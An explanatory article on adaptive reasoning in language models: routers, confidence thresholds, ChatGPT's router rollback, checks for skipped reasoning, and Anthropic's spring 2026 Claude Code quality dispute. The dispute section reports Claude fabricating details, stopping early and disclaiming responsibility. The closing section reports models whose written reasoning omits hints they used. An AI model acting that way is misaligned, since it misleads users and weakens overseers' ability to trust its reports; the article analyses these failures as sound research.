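| Start with thinking off | 45.8% (21.2k) | 36.8% (20.4k) | 43.9% (10.0k) | 75.8% (4.2k) | 74.5% (10.3k) |

No arrangement was best everywhere, and the best one also varied by subject. On programming, Qwen3.5-9B scored 13.9 points higher when it started with thinking off than when it always thought. On mathematics, starting with thinking off scored 4.4 points lower than always thinking, while letting the model choose gained 5.2 points.

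Qwen3.5-9B's higher average with thinking off is weak evidence against reasoning, because the model still wrote about 12,800 tokens per AIME problem. Much of its reasoning had probably moved into the visible answer. The results for gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B are more informative because their answers did become short.

For Seed-OSS-36B and gpt-oss-20B, the router scored slightly lower than choosing at random when to reason would have with the same token use. On Seed-OSS-36B, the router scored 39.2%, while reasoning on a random 52% of problems would have scored about 39.6%. On gpt-oss-20B, the router scored 29.2%, compared with 29.7% for random choice. Letting the model decide when to reason beat random choice with the same token use by about 5 points on Seed-OSS-36B and 6 on gpt-oss-20B, though some of that lead may come from shorter reasoning rather than from picking the right problems.

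A trained router can do better than one that relies only on a difficulty label from the model, but the gains may be small. Ghoshal and colleagues trained a small network to pick one of 12 prompt styles based on a coding model's early internal activity. The styles included a plain prompt and "Think step by step". The router recovered at most 30% of the gap between the plain prompt and a perfect choice for every problem. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best single style in seven of eight settings, and worse in the eighth. It therefore makes sense to compare a router with the best fixed setting before adopting it.

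### Reasoning only when confidence is low

Software can use a model's confidence in its direct answer to decide whether the model should reason. When the model has to pick option A, B or C, the software can read the probability the model gives each letter and treat the highest as its confidence. The software accepts the answer if the confidence is above a chosen threshold and otherwise has the model reason. This works best if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

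In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) built a system of this kind from hybrid models without training them further. It handles decisions with 2 to 16 fixed options, such as which department should get a customer's message. The software inserts an empty thinking block and reads the probability of each option's letter from one forward pass, so the model can't write out any steps. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the software repeats the reading with the options in rotated order and averages the results. For Qwen3.5-27B, at least one rotation changed the top choice on 37.5% of decisions.

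If the confidence is too low, the model then reasons for up to 4,096 tokens, and the software reads the same letters again. Trying a direct answer first adds little time. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, it took about a third of a second, including the rotations, while reasoning took a median of 30.3 seconds.

On 8,359 test decisions, Qwen3.5-27B was right 62.2% of the time when it always answered directly and 82.7% when it always reasoned. The gain was small on routine decisions such as sorting bank customers' questions (77.6% to 80.8%) and large on multi-step ones such as date arithmetic and scheduling (52.3% to 87.5%).

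Ding and colleagues then asked how many direct answers the system could accept while keeping the error rate among them under a target. They chose the threshold on a separate set of labelled decisions. Starting from the strictest threshold, their procedure loosens it step by step for as long as a statistical test supports an error rate below the target, and stops at the first failure. The test is demanding. If the true error rate were 5%, a run of 59 independent decisions without an error would have a probability of

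0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

so 59 flawless decisions are just enough to support a 5% target at the usual level of significance. A 1% target takes about 300.

At the 5% error target, Qwen3.5-27B made 24.5% of the test decisions without reasoning, and 3.9% of those were wrong. At the same target, the 4-billion-parameter model made 6.5% of the decisions without reasoning, and the 9-billion-parameter model made none. Qwen3.8-27B slightly exceeded a 10% target, with an error rate of 10.5%. The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble the labelled ones, so a threshold chosen on last year's support messages may fail after a product launch.

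Accepting only a quarter of the answers means the model must still reason about the other three quarters. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues chose the threshold that used the fewest tokens while keeping accuracy on the labelled set within one point of always reasoning. On the test decisions, this looser threshold gave 81.6% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for always reasoning, but the model still reasoned on 62.4% of decisions and used 81% as many tokens as always reasoning.

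Stopping some of the reasoning early saved more tokens. The software read the letters at several checkpoints and ended the reasoning once the model's confidence was high enough. Accuracy stayed at 81.6%, and token use fell to 72%. The model answered directly in 35.5% of decisions, stopped reasoning early in 25.5% and completed its reasoning in 39.0%. When the software instead stopped every response after 256 tokens, accuracy was 62.7%, barely above that of direct answers. With a 1,024-token limit, it was 77.4%.

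This method needs fixed options. For free-text answers, *DART* (2026) has the model write two answers with thinking off and accepts the result if they agree. If they differ, the model reasons. Agreement is a weaker signal when a model keeps making the same mistake, as Akimitsu found with models that had no reasoning mode. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 30%. Two answers will agree 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time, and about 16% of those agreed answers will be wrong.

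### Why low confidence is a weak guide

Before running their tests, Ding and colleagues set a goal for models to reason on at most half the decisions while staying within 1.5 points of the accuracy of always reasoning. All four models met the accuracy limit but reasoned on 60.6% to 75.1% of decisions. They exceeded half mainly because a direct answer can be wrong on a question that the model would also get wrong by reasoning.

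Reasoning corrected 1,971 of Qwen3.5-27B's direct answers and made 260 correct ones wrong. Per 1,000 decisions, the model was right with or without reasoning on about 591, right only with reasoning on 236, right only without it on 31, and wrong either way on 142. Low confidence suggests that a direct answer is among the 378 wrong ones, but reasoning corrects only 236 of those.

A model can have low confidence in its direct answers whether reasoning would help a little or a lot. On chess puzzles that asked for the best of four moves, the model's direct answers were right 40.4% of the time. Its confidence was appropriately low, so the system had it reason on 97.8% of the puzzles, but reasoning on all of them would have raised accuracy only to 45.8%. Confidence was also low on date comparisons, where the system had the model reason 99.7% of the time, and there reasoning raised accuracy from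 35.5% to 99.0%.

In the invented example, even a perfect detector of wrong direct answers would flag 200 requests, including 60 that the model would still get wrong after reasoning. Real confidence scores also flag many correct answers. If the budget allows only a fixed number of reasoning runs, requests that reasoning would not fix can take the place of ones that it would.

The model reasoned only once on each decision and hit the 4,096-token limit on 19% of all decisions. With a higher limit or a second attempt, it might get a few of the 142 right.

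A better signal would predict whether reasoning changes a wrong answer into a right one. Ding and colleagues asked each model whether it could make the decision at a glance. The replies were worse than the model's confidence at identifying wrong direct answers, but they were better at ranking decisions by how much reasoning would help on three of the four models, and about as good on the fourth. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1, the replies scored 0.49 for Qwen3.5-27B and confidence scored 0.44. The researchers suggest training a router on the gain from reasoning, but have not yet tried it. This would require a labelled sample that the model has answered both with and without reasoning.

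*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that confidence works well in models trained for such decisions. With a threshold of 0.9, its 9-billion-parameter model gained 1.0 point over direct answers, using an average of 596 reasoning tokens per request. Reasoning on every request added no further gain. This partly agrees with *ThinkJev*, in which Ding and colleagues' thresholds also kept most of the accuracy that reasoning added (about 95%) but didn't skip enough of the reasoning.

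How much reasoning a threshold saves also depends on the mix of requests. On JevBench, an outside benchmark with a larger share of short business decisions, Qwen3.5-27B used the same threshold and reasoned on only 29.4% of items. It scored 97.0%, compared with 97.8% when it always reasoned and 89.6% when it always answered directly.

### The rise and retreat of ChatGPT's router

The best-known attempt to make this choice automatically was the router that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. On August 8, Altman announced that this "autoswitcher" had broken for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He didn't say which model handled requests while it was broken. If the fast model handled them all, the effect would resemble the drop from 88% to 80% in the invented example, even though neither model had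 changed.

Altman also promised to adjust which requests got reasoning, to show more clearly which model had answered, and to make thinking easier to turn on manually. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported his assurances that the company was dealing with users' complaints. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a collection of reactions, one user calls the router "a total mistake" that meant having to "pick thinking for everything", and another asks what the underlying router is. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, suggested that routing might nevertheless be the future of AI.

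OpenAI kept the router for GPT-5.1 in November but removed it for users of the free and low-cost Go plans on December 11. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that the aim was "to maximize choice", and these users could still select Thinking manually. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), which appears to summarize reporting by WIRED, gives a more commercial reason. The router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months but had hurt the number of daily active users, who preferred faster answers to better ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers can be better.

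These reports don't show that the router chose badly, because a router could pick exactly the requests that benefit from reasoning and still lose users who won't wait for the answer.

On paid plans, automatic switching became an option instead of the main way to use ChatGPT. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu. In June it became a setting that let Instant, the fast mode, switch to Medium when a request needed more reasoning. OpenAI also changed how much the model reasoned under manual settings. In January it shortened the Standard thinking time because users preferred faster responses, and accidentally shortened Extended too. It corrected Extended on February 4.

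In August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider to set how much the model thinks. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a single model now produced both their instant responses and those that used more reasoning. Free users got a Think button that gives a smaller model more time. The Decoder objected in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that the smaller model was still better than the previous free default.

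As of late November 2026, most people choose for themselves whether the model reasons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro users on the web pick a thinking level because the automatic setting isn't available to them there. Free and Go users have the Think button. When users reach a thinking limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model, so answer quality can still change partway through a conversation.

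OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting called "Higher intelligence", which lets ChatGPT add reasoning while Instant is selected. This can use up the reasoning allowance even if the user hasn't chosen a higher level. On Enterprise and Edu accounts, Instant no longer switches to a higher level automatically, except in workspaces set up for specialized medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Older models may still route requests automatically for safety or personal finance features.

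## Finding out whether a model skipped its reasoning

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned first. Four checks can help, and they are worth doing in order because the first two take seconds and the last costs money. People using a chat window can usually do only the last two.

### Reasoning-token counts

The number of reasoning tokens in a single request is the most direct evidence. Zero means the model wrote no hidden reasoning, whatever the effort level was, while 2,000 means it wrote roughly three pages before it answered.

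The average number of reasoning tokens per request can hide requests where the model skipped its reasoning. Suppose an agent makes 30 requests, reasoning for 1,000 tokens on 27 of them and not at all on the other 3. Its average is 900 tokens, the same as for an agent that reasons for 900 tokens every time. Yet all of its errors may come from the 3 requests without reasoning.

If the software reports only total output, a developer can estimate the amount of reasoning:

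reasoning tokens ≈ billed output tokens − tokens in the answer and any tool calls

If a request is billed for 1,900 output tokens and the model made no tool calls and gave a 400-token answer, it used about 1,500 tokens for reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers pay for the full reasoning rather than the summary they see, so the billed token count won't match the visible text.

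A token count can't show whether the reasoning was sound or whether the answer depended on it. It also leaves out any steps the model wrote in its visible reply.

The same log may show which model did the work, which helps because a poor result from a cheaper model can look like skipped reasoning in the main one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions Reddit users who found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. This was visible only in the detailed logs.

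### Empty blocks and hidden ones

A thinking block with no visible text may be empty, or it may hold reasoning that the company has hidden. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code saves to disk and finding a block with no text, only a 600-character signature. According to McCanna, the signature is the encrypted reasoning, and only Anthropic has the key. The model had therefore reasoned, even though the log contained no readable reasoning.

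| What the response contains | What it means |
|---|---|
| No thinking block, and a count of zero | The model wrote no hidden reasoning |
| A block with a signature but no text | The model reasoned, and the text is hidden |
| A block with a summary | The model reasoned, and the full text is longer or worded differently |
| From an open-weight model, an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them | The block is really empty |

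The last row applies when a developer can see the model's raw output. Some software removes the markers before displaying a response, and then only the raw output can show whether the model skipped its reasoning.

### Steps in the visible answer

If there was no hidden reasoning, the next place to look is the reply, because a model with thinking turned off may reason there instead. The reply can therefore be long and hesitant even when the hidden reasoning count is zero. Only steps that come before the answer qualify as written reasoning.

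An agent's actions can also show that it skipped a step, however much it reasoned. For example, it may edit a file it never opened. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post by a developer of tools for coding agents, recommends using software to watch for such edits, because this requires no access to the reasoning. The sign is imperfect, because the user may have pasted the file into the conversation, and an agent that does open the files can still misunderstand them.

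### A rerun with reasoning forced

The first three checks can show that a model answered directly. To establish that this was a false-short error, a developer also needs to rerun the prompt with reasoning, using the same earlier messages and files.

A developer can force reasoning on a hybrid or open-weight model. If whether to reason is always left to the model, the developer can only raise the effort level or ask for careful thought, then check the token count to see whether the model reasoned.

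A single rerun with reasoning is weak evidence that reasoning fixes a wrong answer. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time whether or not it reasons, a rerun with reasoning after a wrong direct answer will still be right 40% of the time, and reasoning will seem to have fixed the error. Ten runs with reasoning and ten without are more informative. If the model is right 8 times with reasoning and once without, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 200. A difference between 6 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

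A rerun also can't reproduce conditions that nobody knows about. In spring 2026, one cause of bad results in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A rerun in a fresh session would probably have gone well, and the user might have blamed the original failure on bad luck.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In the best-documented dispute over whether a model had stopped reasoning, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, called Claude Code unusable for complex engineering in a report she filed on GitHub in early April. The data came from Ben Vanik's work on a compiler. Vanik also posted a version of the analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), noting that Claude had written it from the logs.

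The analysis covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. It divided most of this time into three periods.

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
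| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the first period, Claude typically read the file it was about to change, looked at related files and searched for other places that used the same code. By March it often read one file, or none, before it started editing. As a result, it inserted new code between a comment and the function the comment described. The self-corrections, such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider", resemble the reasoning that other models moved into their answers when thinking was off.

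Anyone with the logs can count reads and edits without seeing the reasoning, but why reads per edit fell is less certain. The sharpest fall came at the beginning, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, before any change Anthropic has acknowledged. The work also changed, and some kinds of work need far more reading than others. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects.

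Two of the report's most striking numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A script that blocked Claude from stopping early or disclaiming responsibility was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But Vanik built the script in response to such incidents and added each phrase after seeing it, so the earlier count may be zero partly because nothing was checking for those phrases.

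The other is an estimate that the same human effort would have cost $345 at list prices in February and $42,121 in March. The estimate counts only 1,498 requests to the model in February. But the report's percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12, which would be hard to make in so few requests. The February count is probably incomplete.

### Estimating reasoning that nobody could read

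Between March 5 and March 12, Anthropic gradually stopped including reasoning text in Claude Code's responses. Laurenzo's report therefore used the length of each thinking block's signature to estimate the amount of thinking in the 10,725 blocks that had no text. In 7,146 blocks with both text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The report's figures correspond to dividing the signature's length by about 2.65, so a signature of 1,464 characters indicates roughly 553 characters of thinking.

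| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block |
|---|---|
| Jan 30–Feb 8 | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| March 1–5 | 560 |
| From March 12, with all text hidden | 600 |

The method is clever and probably sound within its limits. A commenter on the forum Hacker News believed the signature was a hash, a short code Anthropic used to look up the stored reasoning. But a hash normally has a fixed length, so the correlation fits McCanna's description of encrypted text better.

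The estimates contradict part of the report they appear in. The report says that the removal of the text "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality, and suggests that Anthropic was concealing a cut. But the estimated length of the reasoning had already fallen by two-thirds in late February and hardly changed when the text disappeared, as one would expect if hiding the text had no effect on the reasoning.

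The absolute lengths are also doubtful. Anthropic's interface returned summaries of Claude's reasoning at the time, so the 7,146 visible texts were probably summaries. If so, 2,200 characters is the length of a typical summary, and the full reasoning may have been longer. The relative decline is more trustworthy, as long as Anthropic didn't change the signature's format during those weeks.

A median over thinking blocks also leaves out every turn that had no block, which matters more for detecting skipped reasoning. The logs contain about 13 tool calls per thinking block, so Claude evidently took many actions without reasoning immediately beforehand, but the estimate doesn't show whether that became more common.

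The median can also fall when total reasoning rises. Suppose a model used to write one 2,200-character block of reasoning for a task and now writes the same block plus four of 600 characters between its tool calls. The median block length drops from 2,200 to 600 characters, while the total rises to 4,600. Something like this could have happened here because, according to *Thinking Depth Regression*, the version of Claude released in February could reason between tool calls only with adaptive thinking turned on.

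The report also claims that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning by time of day, but its data give no good reason to think that reasoning had become more variable over the day. Before March 8, the longest hourly median signature was 2.6 times as long as the shortest. Afterwards the ratio was 8.8, which the report took as a sign that the service cut back on reasoning when it was busy. But the longest median, at 1 a.m., came from only 13 blocks, and the second longest, at 6 a.m., from only 50. Without those two hours, the later ratio is also 2.6.

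### Anthropic's first answers

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and Hacker News that hiding the text changed only the display and saved the time needed to write summaries. He added that a Claude model analyzing saved logs might fail to detect that reasoning was still taking place when the text was missing. Vanik's method section contains a possible example. Vanik reports there that a program watching the connection saw no thinking text arrive. This shows that Anthropic wasn't sending the text, but Claude could still have been reasoning.

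Cherny did accept that two changes could have affected how much Claude reasoned. Adaptive thinking had become the default with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 9, and the default effort in Claude Code had dropped to medium in early March. Users could reverse both changes. Cherny closed the GitHub issue.

Then one user sent Cherny the identifiers of five sessions that had gone badly. Cherny replied that Anthropic's records confirmed every request had used high effort, so the lower default couldn't be responsible. In some turns Claude had made up details, including a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of the identifier of a saved code change, and a list of software packages. Those turns contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. As a temporary fix, he suggested a setting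 that turns adaptive thinking off and gives Claude a fixed reasoning budget.

This is much stronger evidence of skipped reasoning than the signature estimates, because Cherny could see which turns had none. But it doesn't prove false-short errors, because he compared different turns rather than the same turn with and without reasoning, and the turns without reasoning may have differed in other ways. Reasoning alone also can't supply the identifier of a saved change, so it could have helped only by leading Claude to look the identifier up.

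After turning off adaptive thinking, the user soon reported more poor sessions. In one, Claude repeatedly corrected itself before finding the answer, and in another it made something up without doing any research. He decided that the change wasn't the solution. Another user reported that the same setting made a huge difference but gave no session identifiers, and *Thinking Depth Regression* mentions a third who saw no made-up details in 20 hours while using 30–40% more tokens. None of them ran the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off, so these reports can't show how often skipped reasoning was to blame.

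By mid-April the complaints had reached the press. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set the effort to max and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy". Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic told Axios that it had changed the default level of reasoning, but not because of a shortage of computing power or its new Mythos model (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*).

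### What the postmortem explains

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect the API, which other companies' programs use.

| Change | In effect | Complaints it can explain | Complaints it can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4–April 7 | Less careful work by users who kept the default | The decline in February, and bad turns at high or max effort |
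| A bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26–April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools, usage limits running out early | Anything before March 26 |
| A word limit on Claude's messages | April 16–20 | Worse coding in those five days | Laurenzo's data and the press reports of mid-April |

Anthropic lowered the default because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic displayed the new setting in the program, but most users left it at medium, and after further complaints the company restored the higher default. The change is barely visible in Vanik's estimates, where the median block was about 560 characters in the first days of March and 600 after March 12. Either these sessions already used their own setting,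 or lower effort mainly reduced something other than the length of a typical block.

The second cause is the most instructive for anyone running the checks above, because Claude did reason but its reasoning was later lost. Claude Code normally sends earlier reasoning back to the model with each request, so that Claude can see why it made its previous edits. To speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour, Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, a bug cleared it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was lost.

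In such a session, every request could have a normal reasoning-token count while Claude still behaved as if it had never thought about the task. To find the fault, a developer would have had to check the input of each request. Anthropic's engineers took over a week to find it. Two internal experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce, and automated tests and code reviews had missed it.

The third change was an instruction to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more, no more than 100 in the final reply. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no problem. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ calls this a 3% drop in quality, which is a broader claim than one evaluation supports. Anthropic doesn't explain how the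 limit caused the drop. The limit may have cut out steps that Claude would have written between tool calls, as short-answer instructions do elsewhere.

The decline in February remains unexplained. Reads per edit and the estimated length of reasoning had both fallen before March 4, the earliest date in the postmortem. Adaptive thinking, introduced on February 9, is an obvious possible cause, but the new model was released with it, and Vanik's workload was also changing.

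The other is the set of turns with no reasoning at high effort. The postmortem neither confirms nor withdraws Cherny's diagnosis, since it doesn't mention adaptive thinking. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the bug may have been the real cause, because to an outside observer a session that loses its reasoning looks like one that never had any. Someone with internal data should be able to tell them apart, since the bug removed reasoning from later requests, whereas Cherny reported that Claude had produced none in the turns concerned. Losing the earlier reasoning could conceivably have made Claude less likely to produce more, but nobody has published a test of this.

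Papailiopoulos's complaint is easier to link to a cause. The two bad weeks he described, shortly before April 14, overlap with the bug, and ignored instructions and repeated mistakes are among its expected symptoms. His effort setting rules out only the lower default as an explanation.

### Reasoning text that does no work

All four checks rely on written reasoning as a sign that the model did some work on the problem. But a model's answer may be fixed before it writes anything, so that the text only justifies that answer. Several people raised this objection in the Hacker News discussion, and one asked whether the reasoning was anything more than "extraneous babble".

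They were responding to a study in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to a passage quoted below Cherny's post. Reasoning text is therefore an unreliable account of why a model gave its answer. But the text can omit an important influence and still contain steps that the answer depends on. For instance, a model might follow a hint to the right method and then need every line of the calculation.

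To find out whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the earlier example, (17 × 23 − 46) ÷ 5, the written steps are 391, 345 and 69. If the software deletes the steps and the model still answers 69, it didn't need them. If it answers 70 without the steps and 69 with them, it needed them. The software can also replace 391 with 381 and let the model continue. A model that relies on its written steps will then get 335 and 67, while one that doesn't use them will still answer 69. This second test is harder to interpret because a model may also reach 69 by detecting and correcting the mistake, which requires reasoning.

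In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it, or replacing it with filler. On three of eight multiple-choice tests, including two of school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, but on AQuA, a test of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Filler of the same length didn't reproduce the benefit of reasoning, and rewording didn't remove it, so the benefit seemed to come from the content of the steps. On most of the tasks, larger models relied less on the written reasoning than smaller ones, which would make sense if they could do more of the work internally.

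Those models are old, but the filler experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 supports the same conclusion. In competition mathematics, text with no content recovered only a small part of the improvement from written reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter on such problems. There is also evidence that some written reasoning contributes little. In *The Curse of CoT*, models wrote down wrong rules before giving the right answer, and in Pradhan and Goley's tests, models expressed doubts about a statistic but still relied on its source.

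Text that comes after the model has found its answer can still be useful. Suppose a model reaches an answer partway through its reasoning on each of 100 problems and spends the rest checking, which corrects 4 wrong answers and spoils no right ones. A test that reported only how often cutting the checking changed the answer would make it look almost useless, because 96 answers would stay the same.

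A long thinking block or a high token count is weak evidence that the model worked on the problem, especially if it could have answered the question directly. A count of zero reasoning tokens is more informative because it rules out hidden reasoning. To test whether the reasoning matters in an open-weight model, a developer can cut it or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Nobody outside the company can do this with a commercial model that hides its reasoning, so the closest available test is to run the same requests repeatedly with more and less reasoning and compare the answers. If they are equally good, the extra reasoning made no measurable difference to that kind of request.
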